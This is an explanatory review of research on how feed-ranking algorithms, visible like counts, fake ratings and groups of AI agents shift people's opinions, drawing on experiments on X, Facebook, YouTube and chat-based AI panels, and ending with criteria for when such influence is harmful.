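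People did not change sides, though. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth toward their own political side and toward the other, barely moved (−0.004 standard deviations). Attachment to a party forms over many years, whereas the Trump investigations were new in 2023 and many people had probably not settled their view of them.

The shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly moved. The sample is too small to test this difference reliably, but the difference fits the evidence that people give more weight to views they already lean toward. It also means the ranked feed mostly moved people further in a direction they were open to.

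The shift towards conservative views may be particular to X at that time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who did not work on the experiment, says he thinks the algorithm promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which in this context happened to be conservative. He thinks similar ranking elsewhere could favour other views.

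### Why switching it off changed nothing

People who left the ranked feed ended up 0.017 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-value implies a range from about 0.03 less conservative to 0.06 more conservative, so the experiment rules out a reversal as large as the 0.12 shift in the other group. The asymmetry is also unlikely to be chance. If turning the ranked feed off exactly undid the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would sum to zero, but they sum to 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.10.

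Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they do not follow, and users start following some of those accounts. Posts from these accounts then appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off does not remove them.

The researchers collected lists of the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who shared their user names. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. A browser extension recorded what some participants would see in a chronological feed. After seven weeks of ranking, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was about nine percentage points larger (range 2.6 to 15.5). Switching the algorithm off did not change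 which accounts people followed.

The table supports the idea that long-standing users of the ranked feed had already shifted. On all three opinions, people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm ended up close to people who had been using it all along. But the long-standing users were younger on average, less likely to have a college education and less likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, though they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways a survey doesn't capture, such as wanting more control over what they see.

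Two results in the table also give reason to doubt that followed accounts are the whole explanation. First, long-standing users of the ranked feed should follow many more conservative accounts than users of the chronological one, but the share following any such account was only 1.8 points higher (9.8% against 8.0%), which could easily be chance. Second, switching the algorithm on led about 4 more people in 100 to follow a conservative account, but about 7 more in 100 to lack a positive view of Zelensky. Some people must have changed their minds because of posts in the ranked feed itself, or because they added to the conservative accounts they already followed.

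A simpler explanation is that people keep opinions after they stop seeing what produced them. Someone who came to distrust Zelensky in the spring has no reason to trust him again in August because the order of posts has changed. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off. To test them, researchers could move chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks, return them all to the chronological one, and have half of them unfollow the accounts they had followed during those weeks. If followed accounts sustain the shift in opinion, it should fade faster in that half.

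### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The earlier experiments on Meta's platforms only tested switching the ranked feed off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The switch did not significantly change their affective polarization, the extremity of their views on issues, or their political knowledge.

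The 2020 Facebook experiment was once the strongest evidence that ranking has little political effect. The X experiment weakens that conclusion, though it also found no effect from switching the ranked feed off. Most Facebook users had already spent years with a ranked feed by 2020. If it had shifted their opinions, three months without it might not have shifted them back.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a different change as part of the same project. They first measured how one-sided American adults' Facebook feeds were. The median user received 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those that leaned the other way. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

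The researchers then ranked like-minded sources lower for some of 23,377 volunteers on Facebook, which cut the share of content from those sources from about 54% to 36%. After three months they found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. The shift on X was also 0.12 standard deviations, so they could have missed a somewhat weaker shift on Facebook.

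The change in content also challenged users' views less than it might seem, because most of the new material came from sources that leaned neither way. Participants interacted with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the reduction. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, while Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts in both X feeds as political. The two teams used different classifiers and different kinds of sample, but a gap that wide is probably real. The same amount of reordering would therefore change the political content seen by a Facebook user much less than that seen by an X user.

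Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also criticised the Facebook comparison because the group that kept the ranked feed was using an unusual version of it. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

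If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and lasted throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained roughly 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. This correction is too large because the fall covered only part of the experiment, although a surge in election rumours may also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and much less their attitudes. But the null result describes a feed Meta had temporarily cleaned up, and a chronological feed might have compared more favourably with the usual version. Guess and colleagues had noted that another ranking system might have given different results. Meta maintained that it had been open about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said that the researchers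 had not discussed the measures widely.

Critics also question how independent the project was. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes Meta as closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods. Nyhan and colleagues reply in their paper that the academics had the final say on the analysis and that Meta could not block any result. Those safeguards protect against Meta suppressing an unwelcome finding, but the academics still depended on the company for the ranking they were testing. The X experiment avoided this problem, but it had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on their assigned feed.

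### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching users to a chronological feed changes everything at once, so it is hard to tell which change had an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's ranked feed and changed only the position of one kind of post. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight features such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension treated a post with at least four of these features as polarizing.

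The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved polarizing posts far down the feed for some people, and for others it added extra polarizing posts that matched their own attitudes. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

A day after the experiment ended, participants rated how warmly they felt toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer polarizing posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. About three quarters of participants reported no noticeable effect on their experience of X, so few could have been giving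 answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The gain in warmth could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.06. One group saw 91% fewer polarizing posts and the other saw 23% more, yet the effects were about the same size. This may be chance, or the added posts may have had a stronger effect because they came from the user's own side. Reading allies' contempt for the other party can show people how their own group feels, and moving toward that feeling would be a form of conformity.

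People who saw fewer polarizing posts also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, and people who saw more felt angrier and sadder, but neither change was detectable in the final survey. No later survey checked whether participants' warmer or colder feelings toward a party also disappeared. Participants rated a party rather than a policy, so the experiment complements the experiment on X's own algorithm, in which policy views changed but affective polarization did not.

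*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes last for months in a larger experiment. From before the 2024 election until early 2025, 9,386 Americans used either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of the alternatives promoted posts that appeal to both parties, one mixed in news from reliable sources, and one also pushed down toxic posts. Taken together, the alternatives lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other fell by about 1.5 degrees, compared with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades.

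The effect is small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, which makes a single significant result less convincing. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, partly because people would write different posts.

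### YouTube recommendations

Many researchers have studied where YouTube's recommendations lead. Gauthier and colleagues list this work among the studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalised selection mostly shows people views they already share. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts that first copied the viewing of real people. Some of these accounts then followed only YouTube's recommendations, and they watched less partisan videos than the real people chose. So users' own choices accounted for more of the partisan viewing than the recommendations did. But automated accounts have no opinions, so this method can't measure persuasion.

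Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a site that imitated YouTube and offered real videos on political issues. The researchers made the recommendations either balanced or slanted toward one side, and found only limited effects on people's policy views. The viewing sessions were short, however, and a single session might change someone's views too little to detect even if the effects of months of similar videos would add up, as the small steps in the opinion models do.

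### Does the feed mostly confirm what users believe?

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X's feed did not fit the expectation that a recommender system that learns from clicks and likes should give people more of what they agree with. In the autumn of 2024, 715 American users filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model rated which values each post expressed.

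Posts from the accounts people followed tended to express the values those people held, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, however, the algorithm was more likely to promote those expressing values the user ranked low, with a correlation of −0.15. It favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules over posts about caring and concern for others.

The mismatch between the ranking and users' values was mostly among Democrats. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered round, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The ranking was roughly neutral toward Republicans' values.

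Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Posts that users liked or reposted usually matched their values. For posts they replied to, the match was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, the software will learn to show them more posts to argue with.

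The evidence for this step is thin because it comes from 961 recorded interactions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of the interactions (about 65) were replies. Ziv Epstein described the study as observational in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In the same article, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that angry replies had been leading people to see more of the posts that provoked them. He added that X had recently given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that provocative content had fallen sharply as a result, so the pattern from 2024 may no longer hold.

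Other research suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what users want. An audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that users only slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose to those in a chronological feed. For political posts, they were less likely to prefer the algorithm's choices, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds ranked by people's stated values differed substantially from their usual feeds.

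In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's ranking algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, but these remained a small minority of the political posts they saw. Their share was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked one. A post can also clash with a user's values while agreeing with their politics. For example, someone who cares most about kindness may follow a progressive activist and then see that activist's cruellest joke about a Republican.

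The feed therefore seems to favor accounts that users agree with and posts that provoke them. The usual explanation of the feedback loop, in which people click on what they agree with and get more of it, describes only some kinds of engagement. Replying to defend an opinion can lead the software to show a person more attacks on it. Because opposing views seldom backfire, these attacks are unlikely to make many people's positions more extreme. They may well make people like the other side less, since a month's worth of opponents' angriest posts is a poor sample of what opponents are like.

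### How much of the shift is conformity

The browser extension in the X experiment recorded the first 100 posts each participant would see in both feeds. The two feeds differed in their politics, but much more in how popular their posts were.

| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
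| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |

A few viral posts raise the averages, so the medians describe the feeds better. The median post in the ranked feed had over 20 times as many likes as the median post in the chronological feed. The ranked feed had only two or three more conservative posts per hundred. These differences alone don't show that the likes changed users' opinions.

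However, content and visible endorsement changed together, and either could explain the result. Users saw more content from activists and less than half as much from news organisations, so they met different facts and arguments. They also saw larger like counts, which they may have taken as evidence that many people found a post convincing (informational influence). Conformity can also occur without like counts, because a user who scrolls past ten posts attacking Zelensky may conclude that this is now a common opinion.

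Some evidence suggests that likes were not the main cause. If they were, Democrats should have moved to the left, since liberal posts in the ranked feed presumably had more likes too, but their views hardly changed. However, very few Democrats thought the Trump investigations unacceptable to begin with, which left little room for movement on that question and weakens this argument. In the Reddit ranking experiment, displayed vote counts also made no detectable difference to which posts people selected.

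In Donati and Song's survey, two critical comments from strangers under each post moved attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, the same as seven weeks of X's algorithm. But the survey participants answered just after reading the comments, whereas the X users were answering questions about politics in general.

When people left the ranked feed, the typical number of likes on the posts available to them dropped from hundreds to dozens, but their opinions did not change. If they had only been going along with a visible crowd (compliance), their views should have drifted back once the crowd was gone. It therefore seems more likely that they had come to hold these opinions as their own (conversion). It is still unclear whether arguments or endorsement changed their minds in the first place.

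Separating the two would take an experiment that varies the feed and the counts independently. Researchers could recruit people who use X's chronological feed and, with an extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues built, assign them at random to four conditions:

- the chronological feed with likes, reposts and reply counts visible
- the chronological feed with those numbers hidden
- the ranked feed with the numbers visible
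- the ranked feed with the numbers hidden

If the shift is as large with the counts hidden, they contribute little, but if it disappears, they are essential. The researchers should also ask participants to guess what share of Americans hold each opinion, as Donati and Song did, to find out whether the feed changes what people think the majority believes. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of seeing many people make them, the extension could show some users ten posts by one activist and others ten posts by ten activists who make the same points. A final survey several weeks after everyone returns to their old feed would test whether the change lasts.

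Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the counts account for half of the 0.12 shift, and the surveys are as precise as those of Gauthier and colleagues. Researchers would then need nearly 5,000 people who start on the chronological feed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two ranked conditions alone. Only 24% of users started on that feed in 2023, so researchers would have to screen about 20,000 active X users, or about 40,000 to fill all four conditions. They would also have to keep participants on desktop computers, where an extension can hide the counts, or persuade X to hide them in its app.

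## Can bots and AI agents produce the pressure of a majority?

Several AI agents that agree with one another can change people's answers, and knowing that the agents are software seems to weaken the effect only a little. The effect is clearest on questions with a correct answer and inconsistent on social and moral ones. Researchers have rarely checked whether it lasts.

### What an artificial majority is worth

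A vote count is evidence for Mira only if the votes came from real people who chose independently. Suppose again that she is 60% sure that the novel she prefers is the better one, and the other novel leads by ten votes. If ten independent buyers produced that lead, her confidence should fall to 17%. If the seller controls all ten accounts, those accounts would have voted for the seller's novel however bad it was, so she should still be 60% sure.

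AI agents, programs that use a language model to converse or act, can mislead her without anyone intending it. Ten agents that run on the same model will often give the same answer for the same reasons. If that model picks the better novel 55% of the time, as one buyer does, and the ten agents always agree, they provide as much evidence as one buyer and should lower her confidence only to 55%.

This calculation concerns informational influence. Normative influence is less likely to apply, since it isn't clear that people would want a chatbot's approval.

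### The same arguments from one agent or several

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the number of agents matters in itself. They randomly assigned 94 participants to talk with one, three or five agents, which the participants knew were AI. Each participant discussed self-driving cars and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Either a single agent gave all the scripted arguments, or several agents took turns giving the same ones.

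When the agents disagreed with them, people who met three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who met one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Three agents also had more influence than one on opinions about video games, but there was no difference on self-driving cars.

The evidence for this effect is fragile. The test statistics imply p-values of about 0.03 for disagreement and 0.02 for video games, and Song and colleagues made four such comparisons on overlapping data. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

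Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a larger group threatens people's sense of freedom. Zhu and colleagues suggested the same reason for the dip at 20 to 1. With about 30 participants per group, the study is also too small to establish that five agents persuade less than three.

Participants reported more pressure to agree when several agents disagreed with them than when one did, rating it about 3.8 out of 7 with three or five agents and 2.9 with one. They did not rate the larger groups as more informative, which makes sense because the arguments were identical. One participant compared five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of".

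But most people felt no pressure. In written answers, one person mentioned it after meeting a single agent, four after meeting three and six after meeting five. Some of the pressure may have come from the agent hosting the discussion, which pointed out that the others agreed. The five-agent group was also nearly seven years younger on average than the one-agent group. Younger people in it tended to report more pressure, so the age difference could account for about 0.2 points of the 0.8-point gap.

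### Unanimous opposition, a lone dissenter and a spreading minority

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how three AI agents split in their opinions. The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each discussed one question of fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question of value, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to 50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages from the agents.

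For some participants, all three agents argued against their first answer in every round. For others, one agent opposed them and two supported them. For the rest, one agent opposed them in the first two rounds, two in the third and all three in the fourth. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four rounds, calculated from Lee and Lee's regression coefficients.

| Question | Agents opposing the participant | Change in either direction | Net movement toward the opposing view | Switched sides at least once |
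|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | All three | 31 | 12 | 46% |
| Factual | One | 24 | 13 | 26% |
| Factual | One, growing to three | 18 | 3 | 37% |
| Value | All three | 11 | 4 | 12% |
| Value | One | 11 | −2 | 9% |
| Value | One, growing to three | 11 | −5 | 9% |

People changed their answers much more on factual statements than on questions of value, whatever the agents did. On factual statements, unanimous opposition produced the largest changes, but many were away from the agents' view. Some participants grew more certain of their first answer, and more than half moved in one direction and then the other.

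One reason may be that the agents opposed whatever a participant first said. Someone who had correctly answered that koalas are not bears then heard three agents argue that they are, and may have found the arguments poor. Participants who started with the wrong answer heard better arguments, because the agents were defending the correct one.

Lee and Lee found no reliable differences in net movement between the three conditions, so this measure does not show that a unanimous group persuades more than a lone dissenter. The measure is also noisy. The second and third groups had identical set-ups for the first two rounds, with one opponent and two supporters, yet their net movement on factual statements differed by about 13 points after the second round, which can only be chance.

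The share of people who switched sides also did not differ significantly between conditions (46% against 26%), although a gap that size would be large if it were real. The experiment had no control group that answered five times without hearing from any agent, so some people may have switched because they reconsidered on their own.

Participants' confidence rose in every condition. On factual statements, it rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when all the agents disagreed with the participant, 10 points when one agent disagreed, and 20 points when the number of disagreeing agents grew. By the end, participants who had seen the opposition grow were significantly more confident than those who had faced one steady dissenter. Some described the growing agreement among the agents as a sign that they had missed something. Others found the agents' changes of position confusing, and one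 reported agreeing in public without being convinced.

Lee and Lee also looked for signs of conversion, because Moscovici held that a consistent minority is more likely to produce it than a majority. On factual statements, 14 of the 43 people who faced a lone dissenter gave answers in every round that were further toward the dissenter's side than their first answer, compared with 10 of the 41 who faced unanimous opposition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's reports of whether they had really changed their minds did not vary with the agents' positions either. The last measurement came minutes after the last message.

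Participants rated the agents as more trustworthy and competent when only one of the three opposed them, and Lee and Lee interpret this as participants giving the dissenter credit. But the ratings average the dissenter with the two agents that took the participant's side, so participants may just have liked being agreed with.

### Panels of AI advisers

In the experiments with scripted or instructed agents, the researchers decided in advance what the agents would agree on, so the agreement carried no information. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied panels whose agreement was informative. Their 348 participants in Japan each made 50 predictions from short profiles. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again.

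Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and could then change their answer. The models were simple decision trees that sometimes disagreed, and each was right 70% of the time. A language model explained their advice in words. Without advice, people were right about 64% of the time.

In two of the three tasks, three advisers improved accuracy more than one did, for example from about 71% to 74% for income. Five advisers brought no further significant gain. The number of advisers had no consistent effect on how often people switched to the panel's view, but the level of agreement among the advisers had a large effect. The table shows how often people gave up their first answer when most of the panel opposed it.

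| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three advisers, split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five advisers, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five advisers, split 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five advisers, split 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When people had five advisers, a single dissenter among them significantly reduced how often people switched their answers about reoffending and dating, but not about income. Asch also found that people conform less to a majority when they have one ally. Unanimity also led people to abandon correct answers. When a panel of three was wrong about someone's income, people who had been right kept their answer 60% of the time if the panel was split and 21% if it was unanimous.

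Following a unanimous panel was still reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. Someone who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with that answer should give it an 88% chance of being correct, compared with 57% for the majority answer of a panel split two to one. The actual advisers were less independent because Tsuchiya and Baba had trained them all on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence. The researchers also did not assign unanimity at random. Advisers tend to agree on clear cases, so people may have switched partly because a second look at a clear profile changed their minds.

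Participants in this study reported little pressure, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and some wrote that they treated the panel as a vote. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, by contrast, adding agents increased pressure but not perceived information. Both results make sense if people consider whether the advisers could have disagreed, since agreement is informative only when it isn't guaranteed.

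### Argument without a crowd

A single AI model can change opinions with no majority behind it. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

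Individual opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 on AI policy, on a scale from 0 to 10. These figures count movement in both directions, and some of that movement would have happened even if people had just answered the questions twice.

Better evidence that the conversations mattered comes from a comparison with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. Across the 65 proposals, the average shifts after talking to a model tended to match the shifts in earlier polls. The shifts among people who had talked about travel showed no such match. The content of the discussion therefore seems to have changed people's views, and in the same direction as informed discussion among citizens.

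The polls brought participants' opinions closer together, but the conversations with AI did not. The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points after the conversations, though this was not significantly different from the increase in the travel group. Talking to one model exposes a person to arguments but not to other citizens who disagree.

In Song and colleagues' experiment, a single opposing agent had no effect, but it recited short, generic arguments. The models that Hewitt and colleagues used could answer each person's own objections and had no assigned side. Having several agents may therefore matter most when their arguments are weak. Testing this would require comparing one agent with several, all conversing freely about the same proposals.

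### Agents inside a human group

On a real platform, agents are more likely to mix with people than to surround one person. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, placed agents in groups of 24 that played a description game. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were across the group at the end, with 1 meaning identical.

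A group of humans alone reached 0.70. The figure was about 0.75 with three agents, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with twelve, and 0.73 with eighteen. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents adapt to the humans and help them agree, a moderate number oppose them, and a large number prevail over them.

The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen used words such as "triangle" and "square". The humans in the group with eighteen agents adopted its final description even though they agreed with it less than the humans in the other group agreed with theirs. That looks like compliance, but the game rewarded people for matching their partners whether or not they agreed with the wording.

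Each number of agents was apparently tested with only one group, so chance may explain some of the rise and fall. In the Music Lab experiments, different songs became hits in groups that started under the same conditions. When Chen and colleagues repeated the eight-agent condition with a weaker model, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. They attribute this to the weaker model's inconsistent wording, but a different group of people might also have changed the result with the original model.

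### False votes and ratings

The clearest measurements of false signals on real platforms come from researchers who planted the signals, as Muchnik and colleagues did with votes on the news site. A single planted vote is not the same as a campaign by many coordinated accounts, which is difficult to study openly. Lee and Lee mention a recent persuasion experiment that used undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. Its researchers withdrew the experiment after a public backlash.

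A false account can influence people without persuading them directly. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) cites two examples. Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas (2016) found that fake reviews can change how visible an item is online. In work by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, a single bot influenced a group by changing what a recommender system learned, and therefore what it showed people.

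Fujisaki and Yang simulated this process with 50 items of known quality and one dishonest reviewer. The honest reviewers gave accurate ratings with some random error, but were more likely to rate items that already had a high average. False ratings did the most damage when the items had no earlier reviews, much less when each item already had two honest reviews, and almost none when each had five or ten.

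Arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose an item deserves two stars and receives one false five-star rating. Its average is 5 with no other reviews, 3 with two honest reviews, 2.5 with five and about 2.3 with ten. How well honest reviews correct the average depends on their ratio to false ones, so the threshold of five to ten applies only to a lone false reviewer. With ten false ratings, it would take 50 honest ones to bring the average down to 2.5.

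In the simulation, a dishonest reviewer who targeted a couple of items did more harm than one who rated many. Fujisaki and Yang explain that distorting every item at once reduces the differences that draw people to popular items. False ratings also promoted the worst item more reliably than they demoted the best one. Much of the damage disappeared when a tenth of the later users preferred to look at items with low averages, because these users did not flock to the falsely promoted item.

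Fujisaki and Yang chose a value for how strongly popularity influences users instead of estimating it from a real site, so their model cannot show how much damage a false review does in practice. Its conclusion about timing is more robust and fits the news-site experiment, in which the false vote arrived as soon as a user posted a comment.

### Does it help to know that the majority is artificial?

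The most direct test varied only who people believed was disagreeing with them. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) asked 138 British students to judge privately whether people who had done something questionable, such as getting a job through a family friend, were mainly good or bad. Later the students judged the same cases in virtual reality after three avatars, which always gave the opposite answer. The researchers told some students that other participants controlled the avatars, and the rest that AI did.

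Students reversed 30% of their judgements when they believed the avatars were human and 26% when they believed the avatars were AI. The difference was not significant, with a range from 9 points less conformity to AI to 1 point more. Bocian and colleagues cite two earlier virtual-reality experiments, one with blackjack and one with Asch's line-judgement task, in which it also made no difference whether people thought humans or computers controlled the other players.

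But the study had no group that judged the cases twice without avatars. Bocian and colleagues argue that moral judgements are stable, citing correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between ratings about a week apart. If the underlying opinions follow a bell curve and people divide evenly between "good" and "bad", correlations of that size mean that 25 to 30% of the judgements would reverse without pressure. The avatars may therefore have had little influence whoever controlled them, in which case the similar result for humans and AI is weak evidence about which has more influence. The data also date from 2019 and 2020, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

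There is some evidence that people are less willing to adopt wording they think came from an AI. After the description game, Chen and colleagues showed the human players some of their exchanges and asked them to guess whether each partner had been human and to rate, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. Ratings were about half a point lower when players thought the partner was AI. The difference reversed in the group with eighteen agents, but that group had only six humans. The players were guessing, so some may have decided that a partner was AI because they disliked the description.

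Making AI advisers look human did not strengthen their influence either. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some of their panels names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, and people switched about as often as they did with plain panels.

People's suspicion that agents are coordinating may matter more than the label "AI". In a shorter paper on their experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee report that when agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred that they were working together and held more firmly to their own first answer. Some participants dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the one that disagreed. Participants gave these explanations afterwards, and those who had already decided to keep their answer had a reason to find the agents suspicious.

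On this evidence, a majority still influences people who are told it consists of AI agents. They most need to know whether the agents reached their answers independently, and the AI label leaves that out. To measure how much independence matters, researchers could show everyone the same three agents, but tell some people that one model writes all the messages and others that three companies built the agents separately. If people treat the agents' agreement as evidence, those told about the single model should change their answers less. Any remaining influence would have to come from pressure, the arguments themselves, or people's failure to take the shared model into account.

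Outside the laboratory, false accounts usually pose as people, so users aren't warned that the accounts are fake before being influenced by them. The suicide-note experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard suggests that learning the truth later may not be enough to undo the accounts' influence.

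## When is this influence harmful, and what reduces it?

Influence from other people's choices is harmful when the information about those choices is false, when the people making them copied one another, when someone times the influence to reach a user whose commitment has weakened, or when the user would object if they knew how it worked. In other cases, following others is often sensible. Several remedies reduce particular distortions, but few tests of them measured opinions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommender systems and assess their risks, and regulators had only begun to challenge ranking by engagement in late 2026.

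### Telling useful influence from harmful influence

Suppose Mira can pick the better of two novels 60% of the time. If 25 readers who share her taste each do equally well and choose independently, their majority will be right about 85% of the time. Following the majority improves her choices and doesn't require her to read either novel first, so a bookshop that hid all its ratings would make her choices worse.

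That benefit depends on conditions that a website can break, so four questions help to identify harmful influence:

- Is the signal false? A seller's invented majority carries no information about a novel.
- Did the people behind it copy one another? Nobody need have behaved badly, but a thousand sales may contain only a few independent judgements.
- Does the timing exploit weak commitment? The same true fact can arrive when it helps someone decide, or when they are least able to resist it.
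- Would the user object on learning how it worked?

The last question is hypothetical because people seldom notice this kind of influence, as the Reddit ranking experiment found, but it can still be applied to real cases. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok used about 10% of its users as a control group, withholding from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Probably few of those users would have agreed to this.

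A user's objection can't settle every case, since people may resent a recommendation that helps them or happily accept one that doesn't.

### Advice to sellers

Zhu and colleagues end their 2011 preprint with advice for online sellers. They suggest that sellers wait some time after a customer has made a similar choice before showing opposing preferences, gently report that a few people chose the alternative instead of announcing that thousands did, and use the time customers take to decide to spot choices that social influence could reverse.

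A shop could follow this advice with real counts and pass the test for false signals. The counts might still mislead, because the shop can choose to show them only when they favour the product it wants to sell, and earlier buyers may have been influenced by the counts they saw.

The timing is harder to defend. The advice is to wait because customers resist less by then, although the information is no more useful after the wait. Few shops would want to tell customers that they delayed it for this reason. A shop that measures hesitation can also use it to choose whom to target.

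A seller could fairly argue that a single customer who hesitates is nearly indifferent, so loses little by switching and may have the most to learn. But small losses add up across many customers. If 1,000 customers have each picked the cheaper of two sofas, the laboratory effect of 22.4 percentage points would move about 224 of them to the more expensive one. If it costs €50 more, the shop takes an extra €11,200 from people who mostly had no strong reason to pay it. A fairer shop would show the same counts at the same moment before purchase, whether they supported or opposed the customer's first choice.

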